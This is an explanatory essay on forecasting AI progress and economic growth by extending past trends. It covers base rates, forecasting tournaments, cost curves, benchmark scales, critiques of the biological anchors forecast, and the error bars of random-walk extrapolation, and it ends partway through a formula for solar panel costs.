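# Forecasting AI and economic growth by extending trends, and how to choose the trend

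## What a first-pass forecast is

Forecasters of artificial intelligence and economic growth often start with a series of past data, such as world output by year or the computing power behind the largest AI models, and assume that something about it will continue. A first-pass forecast is the number they get this way, before adjusting for anything peculiar to the case. *Course Overview*, which introduces a forecasting course that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt taught at Berkeley, distinguishes this kind of work from statistical modelling. Forecasters often have ten or fewer data points, rather than the thirty or more closely related ones a modeller may have, so they also rely on loose analogies and judgment.

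### Zeroth-order forecasts and base rates

The simplest forecast assumes that nothing much changes. A student who looks through a homework sheet may estimate that it will take seven hours, although the last three sheets took between 12 and 16. In the lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, Steinhardt advises the student to ignore the details of the sheet and average the times for the last three to five. This is called a zeroth-order forecast, after the mathematical practice of approximating a varying quantity by a constant.

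The method also suits some public statistics. Steinhardt asked his students how many people the United States deported in 2018, under Donald Trump. The answer was 337,287, less than 2% more than the 332,227 deported in 2016, under Barack Obama. Averaging the three years to 2016 would have given about 354,000, and averaging the five years to 2016 about 382,000, so even here the forecast depends somewhat on how far back the forecaster looks. Continuing the decline of 2013 to 2016 for two more years would have given about 266,000, which is 21% too low. Steinhardt would not trust the method for border apprehensions, which had varied much more in the past.

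When a question has no series to average, a forecaster can use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, another chapter of the same notes, Steinhardt asked in November 2021 how likely it was that Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who had left office by that point in their terms gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Actuarial tables imply that a man of 78 had roughly an 85% chance of surviving the rest of the term. All three reference classes are defensible. Biden was still president on that date, which is consistent with all three estimates, so we cannot tell from the outcome which was best.

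The freedom to choose a reference class is easy to abuse. Steinhardt cites an article that gave Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election because it placed him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, because the writer's definition assumed the conclusion. Steinhardt recommends using the simplest class available, adjusted only for objective and obviously important factors such as age, or averaging over many different classes.

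Events that have never happened have a base rate of zero, but few forecasters would call them impossible, and they matter a good deal in forecasting new technology. Laplace's rule of succession gives such events a nonzero probability. After *s* occurrences in *n* trials, the probability of an occurrence in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, someone who was late to both of the first two meetings has a one in four chance of being on time for the third. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every underlying probability is equally likely. It therefore gives 50% to an event with no trials, which Steinhardt thinks is far too high for, say, the resignation of the first American president. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial, and there is no obvious number of past occasions on which France and the United States might have gone to war.

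### First-order forecasts

A first-order forecast assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. In February 2020, a forecaster could have made one by plotting the number of Covid cases, extending a line through the recent points, and working out what that many cases would mean for hospitals and daily life. This would have been better than assuming that the world at the end of March would look much as it did in mid-February. Steinhardt thinks most people did assume this, although few would have said that the number of cases would stay the same.

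"Rate of change" can mean two things, however. It may be a fixed amount each year or a fixed percentage, and over long periods the difference is very large. The growth rate of a quantity is its change over a period divided by its value at the start. When the growth rate stays the same from period to period, growth is constant (exponential, in mathematical terms), and the quantity takes the same time to double however large it has become. For a yearly growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is

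ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer for low rates.

After n years, a quantity that starts at 100 reaches 100 × 1.02ⁿ if it grows 2% a year and 100 × 1.07ⁿ if it grows 7% a year. It doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.02 = 35.0 years at 2% and in ln 2 / ln 1.07 = 10.2 years at 7%.

| | 2% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 100 | 100 |
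| Doubling time | 35.0 years | 10.2 years |
| Value after 10 years | 121.9 | 196.7 |
| Value after 35 years | 200.0 | 1,067.7 |

The faster-growing quantity is 1.6 times the slower one after ten years and 5.3 times after 35. If it had gained 7 units every year, as it did in the first, it would have reached 345 after 35 years instead of 1,068.

Forecasters usually plot constant growth on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 400 to 800. The next table shows a quantity doubling three times.

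| Doublings so far | Value | Rise since last row | Logarithm (base 10) | Rise in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 2.000 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 2.301 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 2.602 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 2.903 | 0.301 |

The value rises by more in each row, but its logarithm always rises by 0.301. At a constant growth rate, each of these rises also takes the same time, 10.2 years at 7% and 35.0 years at 2%. The logarithm plotted against time is therefore a straight line, about 3.4 times as steep at 7% growth as at 2%.

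A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents growth by a constant percentage, while one on an ordinary chart represents growth by a constant amount. Steinhardt's notes apply both to British Covid cases. On an ordinary scale, the line through 15 to 25 February 2020 adds about 0.002 cases per million each day. On a logarithmic scale, a line fits late January to late February badly because cases were flat for most of that time. A line fits the end of February to the middle of March much better, and it predicts many more cases.

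Nothing can grow at a constant rate forever in a finite world. Early in 2020, Covid cases were doubling perhaps every 4.5 days. It takes just under 25 doublings to get from 300 cases to the whole human population, so at that pace everyone would have caught the disease in about 111 days. Tesla's revenue grew around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and another fifteen years of that growth would have made its revenue more than half the size of the American economy.

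The Tesla example is also a conflict between two first-pass forecasts, since anyone who expects the make-up of the American economy to stay roughly as it is cannot also expect Tesla to keep growing at 50%. Steinhardt sides with the zeroth-order forecast for Tesla but the first-order one for Covid, because rising cases were a better guide than the past absence of lockdowns. He gives no general rule for settling such conflicts and sets the problem to his students as an exercise, though he thinks most people underestimate how long trends last.

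### The evidence from forecasting tournaments

Experts have found these crude methods hard to beat. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting, and published the results in 2005. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly worse than simple algorithms that extrapolated more of the same. A minority of experts, who were more eclectic and less sure of themselves, did better. Even they "only barely beat" rules such as "always predict no change" or "predict the recent rate of change", according to a passage from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Those two rules are the zeroth-order and first-order forecasts. Formal statistical models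 outperformed both the experts and the simple rules, so a first-pass forecast is a standard to beat rather than the best forecast available.

Tetlock's experts had worked alone and anonymously, with nothing to win. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence community, funded a forecasting contest among five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that thousands of volunteers on the project made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events.

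IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, a measure from meteorology that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each possible outcome, the forecaster's error is the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). These errors are squared and added up for each forecast, and the Brier score is the average of the sums over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

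Because the score squares each error, a forecaster can expect her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is 2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²], which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Brier also calculated the score for forecasting only the base rate. In his example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecaster scored 0.19. The difference measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate.

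The score on a single question is mostly luck. The 92% forecast for Biden scores 0.013 and the 84% forecast 0.051, but that gap is not a good reason to choose one method over another. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone.

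Over many questions, clear differences appeared. At the end of each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

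| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' scores were 46% lower than those of untrained individuals in the first week of a question and 73% lower in the last. They were 38% and 56% lower than those of trained teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a better-known figure of 60%, but this is the margin by which the project's best algorithms for combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group.

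*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Chance alone would have kept about 2%, so luck does not explain their lead. It is harder to say how much of the lead is talent, because superforecasters also worked with one another and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams. They are not a separate kind of person either, since the project gave the label to its top 2% and, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out, every group has a top 2%.

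The tournament's results also give some support to first-pass forecasting. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously. The project's training module taught people to look for reference classes and to extrapolate quantities over time. It took less than an hour and improved scores by 6 to 11%. When trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes correlated with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo wonders whether this is just because questions with a good reference class are easier.

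All of this evidence concerns the near future. Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Superforecasters may well keep some advantage on questions about AI or economic growth in 2040, since their habits seem to apply to many kinds of questions, but the tournament did not test this.

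### Several trends through one past

A forecaster who accepts the first-order method still has to decide which trend to extend. In an example from Steinhardt's notes, the computing used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. When he revisited the lecture a year later, the record had risen from 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations, for the model Megatron-Turing NLG, to 2.53 × 10²⁴, for PaLM, and he noted that the recent pace looked more like a doubling each year. Both rates describe the same quantity and are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but over five years the first multiplies computing by 100,000 and the second by 32. One reason to distrust the second rate is that it rests on just two models, but the first leaves out the most recent years. A forecaster could also extend the past by treating the drop from tenfold to twofold as the trend and expecting growth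 to slow further.

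## Choosing the quantity to extend

In late February 2020, someone forecasting the state of hospitals could have extended the trend in Covid cases or in available intensive-care beds. Cases were starting to grow exponentially, which implied a crisis. The number of available beds had hardly moved, and a forecaster who extended that trend "wouldn't have thought much would change", as Steinhardt points out in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*. The two forecasts disagree only because they extend different quantities.

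A made-up example shows why the number of free beds gave so little warning. Suppose a country has 300 cases and 4,000 intensive-care beds, cases double every 4.5 days, and one case in fifty needs a bed and keeps it. Patients fill 6 beds at the start and 28 beds ten days later. The number of free beds falls only from 3,994 to 3,972, and a straight line through those two values reaches zero after about five years. If cases keep doubling, the beds run out on day 42. The growth was hard to see in the number of free beds, but a logarithmic chart of patients in intensive care would have shown it.

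Steinhardt leaves the choice of variable to his students as a discussion question. Karnofsky gives a partial answer in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, where he suggests looking for an underlying quantity that changes regularly and causes the outcome. Someone who has watched water warm from 70°F to 150°F can forecast that it will boil at 212°F, even though it has no bubbles yet. Climate scientists likewise forecast temperatures from greenhouse gas emissions, and they expect much more warming than a line through recent temperatures would suggest. In these cases the forecaster knows at least roughly how the underlying quantity affects the outcome, but that relation is much less certain for AI.

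### Inputs or outputs

Forecasters can extend trends in AI's inputs, such as computing power and spending, or in its outputs, such as test scores and revenue. Inputs are easier to measure and probably steadier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. It treats inputs as informative because computing trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money. But a forecast of computing power doesn't by itself show what AI will be able to do.

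Outputs are closer to what most people want to know, but they are hard to put on a scale. Karnofsky would like to plot the "impressiveness" of AI systems over time and see when the line reaches human level. He doubts that anyone could define impressiveness in a way that experts would accept, because he has often heard one AI researcher call a result huge and another call it minor. AI systems also don't acquire abilities in the order that people do. They played superhuman chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. Revenue can be measured in dollars, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly firms adopt existing systems.

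### Calendar time or cumulative effort

A trend also needs a horizontal axis. Most forecasters use the date, but they could use the amount of work done so far, and there is good evidence on this choice from the costs of ordinary technologies. Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to time:

*y* = *B* × exp(−*mt*),

where *y* is the cost of one unit after *t* years, *B* is a constant and *m* is the rate at which the cost falls. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to cumulative production *x*, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

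*y* = *B* × *x*⁻ʷ,

where *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Under Moore's law the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so it stops falling if production stops.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and several other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They backtested each formula by fitting it to the data up to a given year and comparing its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that used both time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

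The two laws performed so similarly because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If it grows at a rate *g*, so that *x* = *A* × exp(*gt*), then the logarithm of production rises linearly with time, and substituting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. Devendra Sahal noticed this relationship in 1979, and the data of Nagy and colleagues fit it closely.

For example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the cost of solar panels fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, or about 37% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *w* of 0.38, which matches their direct estimate. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore cut the cost by about 23%. The next table uses these rates to forecast the cost ten years ahead, as a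 percentage of today's.

| Growth of cumulative production | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 37% a year, as before | 30% | 30% |
| 17% a year (half the logarithmic rate) | 30% | 55% |
| 89% a year (twice the logarithmic rate) | 30% | 9% |

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecasts if production keeps growing as it did before, but very different ones if its growth changes. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts. They think Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, provided that experience actually lowers costs.

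Wright's law also has an unfair advantage in these tests, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to forecast too. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law on their 51 technologies. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a falling price can raise production. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the war rather than the price determined demand. They found that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. If the same is true of solar panels, the cost in the second row of the table would end up between 30% and 55%.

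### Raw or transformed scores

Test scores are the most common measure of what AI models can do, and researchers usually report them as percentages. A percentage cannot go above 100, so a model's score can stop rising while its abilities are still improving.

Suppose that a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and that its score depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve:

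score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table assumes that *a* is 4 and that capability rises by half a unit a year.

| Year | *C* − *D* | Score | Rise since last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.8% | – |
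| 1 | −0.5 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 3 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| 4 | 1.0 | 98.2% | 10.1 points |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through years 0 and 1 will predict a score of 42% for year 4, and one who uses years 2 and 3 will predict 126%. Someone looking back in year 4 might conclude that progress had slowed sharply, although capability rose as fast in the last year as in any other. Converting each score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) removes the distortion, because the converted scores lie on a straight line. But this works poorly near 0% and 100%, where a few lucky answers or faulty questions can change the converted score a lot. Most tests now reach that range within a few years.

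In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (2025) deal with this by combining many tests (benchmarks) into one scale. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each test, that together best reproduced the scores through the logistic formula. Models that took more than one test connect the tests to each other. For example, if a model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and both have a slope of 1, the hard test must be 4.4 units more difficult. These connections let us compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones. The zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

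GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, then the strongest model, scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The trend is close to a straight line, even though the fit didn't use dates. Extending it for three years gives about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of forecast with data up to September 2024, and it was slightly too low for the following year, probably because companies had begun to release models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI now keeps an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

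The difference between calendar time and effort matters here as well. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if the computing power used in training stayed fixed. Over three years that is 0.9 units, compared with 1.65 at the trend rate of 0.55 a year. A forecaster who extends the 0.55 trend is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that companies will keep increasing the computing power they use.

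The scale also depends on which tests go into it. Splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight. Tests of mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented, and a single number can't show that a model is better at some things than others. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than the scale predicts on a programming test and worse on one that uses images. Still, the predicted scores are fairly close to the real ones on tests that many models have taken, and I see no better way in this literature to build a long series from tests that stop being useful so quickly.

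### What the height of the line means

Even a very regular trend may not help us predict what we want to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But while forecasters can extend the trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text, nobody knows what level of perplexity goes with a given level of skill at chess until someone builds the model and tests it.

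This objection is serious for forecasts of when AI will reach some new ability, but weaker for forecasts of the next few years. Past models give us some information about what a score means. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that their scale closely tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. But a forecaster has to extend this relation beyond the models it was based on, just when the answer matters most. In Karnofsky's example, we can see the water getting hotter but don't know at what temperature it boils.

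Erdil (2025) makes a related complaint in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks that extending current performance works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but badly for tasks that it can't do at all, since a score of zero has no trend to extend. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, but deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that had no entry for answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images.

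The same assumption can enter an economic forecast through a single number. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's simplified version of the calculation, AI could affect 20% of tasks, automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, and productivity on them would rise by 17.6%. Multiplying the three gives 0.8%. The 20% includes only tasks that language models much like those of 2023 could affect. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 2.4%.

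Erdil's examples are better evidence against some forecasts than others. Frey, Osborne and Ng described what AI could do at the time, and none of them fitted a curve to a series. Their failures tell us little about a combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues, which can add new tests once models score near the maximum on old ones. But scores of zero are a problem for that scale too. When nearly all models fail a new test, the fit probably overestimates the test's difficulty, so the forecast date for passing it would be too late.

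For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible and roughly what resources they require. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning to do what an adult does takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper bound that Erdil derives from the physical limits on computation.

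To get a probability, he assumes that developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and that the total needed for human-level AI is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining powers of ten. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that covers three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

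Erdil's method avoids relying on what AI can do now, but he has to guess how much computation it will take to find the algorithm, which nobody knows. If the search could take at most 10⁴⁰ operations, the same calculation would give 30% instead of 20%, and there are no data to choose between them.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known attempt to combine measured trends with an estimate from the brain is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation the brain does, worked out how much it would take to train a neural network of that size, and adjusted for better algorithms. She then asked when someone could afford that much computation.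 Since she was unsure how much training would be necessary, she averaged several estimates, including one that counted all the computation animal brains had done during evolution.

The forecast therefore depends on how large the gap was in 2020 and how fast it was closing. Three trends determined the speed: how much companies would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how much less computing each task would need as algorithms improved. These three factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Forecasters call the product effective computing power.

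Alexander compared the assumptions with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's figures. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, had expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, though they did not account for companies training models for longer. They also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, roughly tripling each year. This underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

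Alexander puts the gap at about twelve powers of ten. The table shows how long it would take to close from 2020 at different rates, ignoring the uncertainty in Cotra's model and any limits on spending.

| Assumption about algorithms | Yearly growth of effective computing power | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, as in the forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 68% a year, the rate in Cotra's main source | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
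| 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| 200% a year, with computing power also corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The dates from the full models moved by a similar amount. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Davidson moved it to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research, and the date became 2030 when Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, the 68% a year in the table. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements. By 2019 AlexNet's performance was an easy target. Cotra had extended the trend for the wrong task, and she then slowed it further because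 she thought a narrow test would exaggerate progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The corrected rate is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. In the simplified calculation, with computing power growing at its actual rate, the gap closes in nine years with a sixfold yearly improvement, 22 years with none, and five years with a fiftyfold one.

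Some critics think that Cotra's more serious mistake was in estimating the gap in efficiency between the algorithms of 2020 and the brain. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case, and in *Open Thread 422* Alexander passes on a more specific version from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra judged that the algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet algorithms that improve by 30% a year become about 190 times as efficient in 20 years, and those that improve threefold a year become more than a billion times as efficient, so the same estimate can't be right for dates 20 years apart.

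Alexander responds to worries about the gap by arguing that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the result. Errors in the gap also matter less when growth is fast. A thousandfold error moves the date by more than five years if effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, but by less than three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Still, we have data only on the growth rates. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Cotra was forecasting, so the corrected model isn't shown to be right just because 2030 is close to many current forecasts.

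### Checking one trend against another

Any one series can mislead, so Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to compare several imperfect signals. Such comparisons can show that a trend cannot last. When the computing used in the largest AI experiments was growing tenfold a year, Steinhardt calculated that it would match the world's whole hardware budget within six or seven years. A forecaster who extended the trend for ten years would also have needed a reason to expect enormous growth in hardware spending.

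Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence when they share information or assumptions. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they treat this as a stronger signal than any one method alone. The signal would be stronger if the methods were independent, but people who answer surveys or bet in prediction markets have often read about the models. Cotra's and Davidson's models used the same low figure for algorithmic progress, so comparing them could not have revealed the error.

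Separate data sets can share a flaw. Cotra had two sources besides the AlexNet study. In linear programming, the time to solve a standard set of problems had halved about every 13 months, and a summary of progress in six other areas gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. These agreed reasonably well with AlexNet's 16 months. But threefold progress a year means halving every seven or eight months, faster than any of them. All three sources measured progress on fixed, well-defined problems, so a fourth of the same kind would probably not have helped. Data on each year's most advanced models might have helped, but Cotra knew of no such study in 2020.

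## Fitting the trend and stating its margin of error

Once a forecaster has chosen a quantity, she plots its past values on an ordinary scale and on a logarithmic one, fits a line to whichever plot looks straighter, and extends the trend from the latest value. She also backtests the method on earlier data, as Nagy and colleagues did with their cost formulas, and puts an interval around the forecast. The backtest should come first if possible, because past forecast errors are the best guide to the interval's width.

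Plotting also helps catch bad data. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow published figures for 1909 to 1949 in which the points for the last seven years lay on a line parallel to the earlier ones but above it. He spent half a page explaining this shift, which a critic then traced to arithmetic mistakes, as Armstrong (2001) recounts in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*.

### Regression lines and random walks

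There are two common ways to extend a trend, and they differ in how they treat the latest value. Let *y*ₜ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. A regression line assumes that

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt* + *e*ₜ,

where *y*₀ is the starting level, *μ* is the yearly change and *e*ₜ is a temporary error. A year of unusually high costs has no effect on the next year. A random walk with drift assumes instead that

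*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *n*ₜ is a shock that stays in the level from then on. The forecast is the latest value plus the average past change, the drift, for each year ahead.

Suppose a product cost 100, 90, 81, 73 and 66 in successive years and then jumped to 80. The table shows each method's forecast, with both fitted to the logarithms of the costs.

| Method | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
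|---|---|---|
| Regression line | 65 | 51 |
| Random walk with drift | 77 | 64 |

The regression line implies that the cost will fall by almost a fifth within a year, because it treats the jump as temporary. The random walk starts from 80. The two methods give similar forecasts when the first and latest values lie close to the fitted line, and the forecasts differ most just after a jump.

Neither assumption is always right, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts of technology costs on average, especially for the near future. Its weakness is that the average change depends only on the first and last values, so if the figure of 80 is a measurement error, it distorts both the starting point and the slope. Armstrong suggests averaging several estimates of the current level, which seems sensible when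 the latest figure is doubtful.

### Why the error grows

A random-walk forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and since they partly cancel out, their combined variance grows in proportion to the distance forecast. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift, and she repeats that mistake for every year ahead, so this part of the squared error grows with the square of the distance. More past data reduces the second problem but not the first. Farmer and Lafond put the two together in one formula:

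E[(*ℰ*/*K̂*)²] = [(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Here *ℰ* is the forecast error in logarithms, *K̂* is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, and *τ* is the number of years ahead. E stands for the average over many forecasts. The first fraction allows for the fact that *K̂* is only an estimate, and the formula holds only if *m* is greater than 3. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of *K̂*:

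| Past yearly changes used | 5 years ahead | 15 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 33 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Fitting the trend to 16 past changes instead of 5 nearly halves the typical error of a 15-year forecast. Increasing the number from 16 to 33 helps much less, and future shocks would cause a large error even with unlimited data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They took six successive yearly values (five changes), forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total. A series of 20 values yields 105 forecasts, but these overlap so much that they provide far less information than 105 independent ones. They allowed for the overlap by running the same procedure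 on simulated data.

The errors grew with forecast distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so a good year for a technology tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every distance. The match isn't independent confirmation, because they chose that value to fit the errors, and estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. It is still some evidence for the model, because a single value had to fit 20 different distances. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, also reduced the errors about as much as the theory predicts.

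I think the test makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the remaining 53 at random made little difference, but this check doesn't correct for excluding the other 13.

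They also found that technologies that improved faster had more variable yearly changes. Transistor costs, for example, fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year with a standard deviation of 0.24, while both figures for milk production were 0.02. If AI trends behave the same way, their speed is a reason to use wider intervals.

### A worked interval for solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. When shocks carry over, the variance of the forecast error becomes

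*K̂*² × *A*\*/(1 + *θ*²),

where

*A*\* = −2*θ* + [1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²] × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

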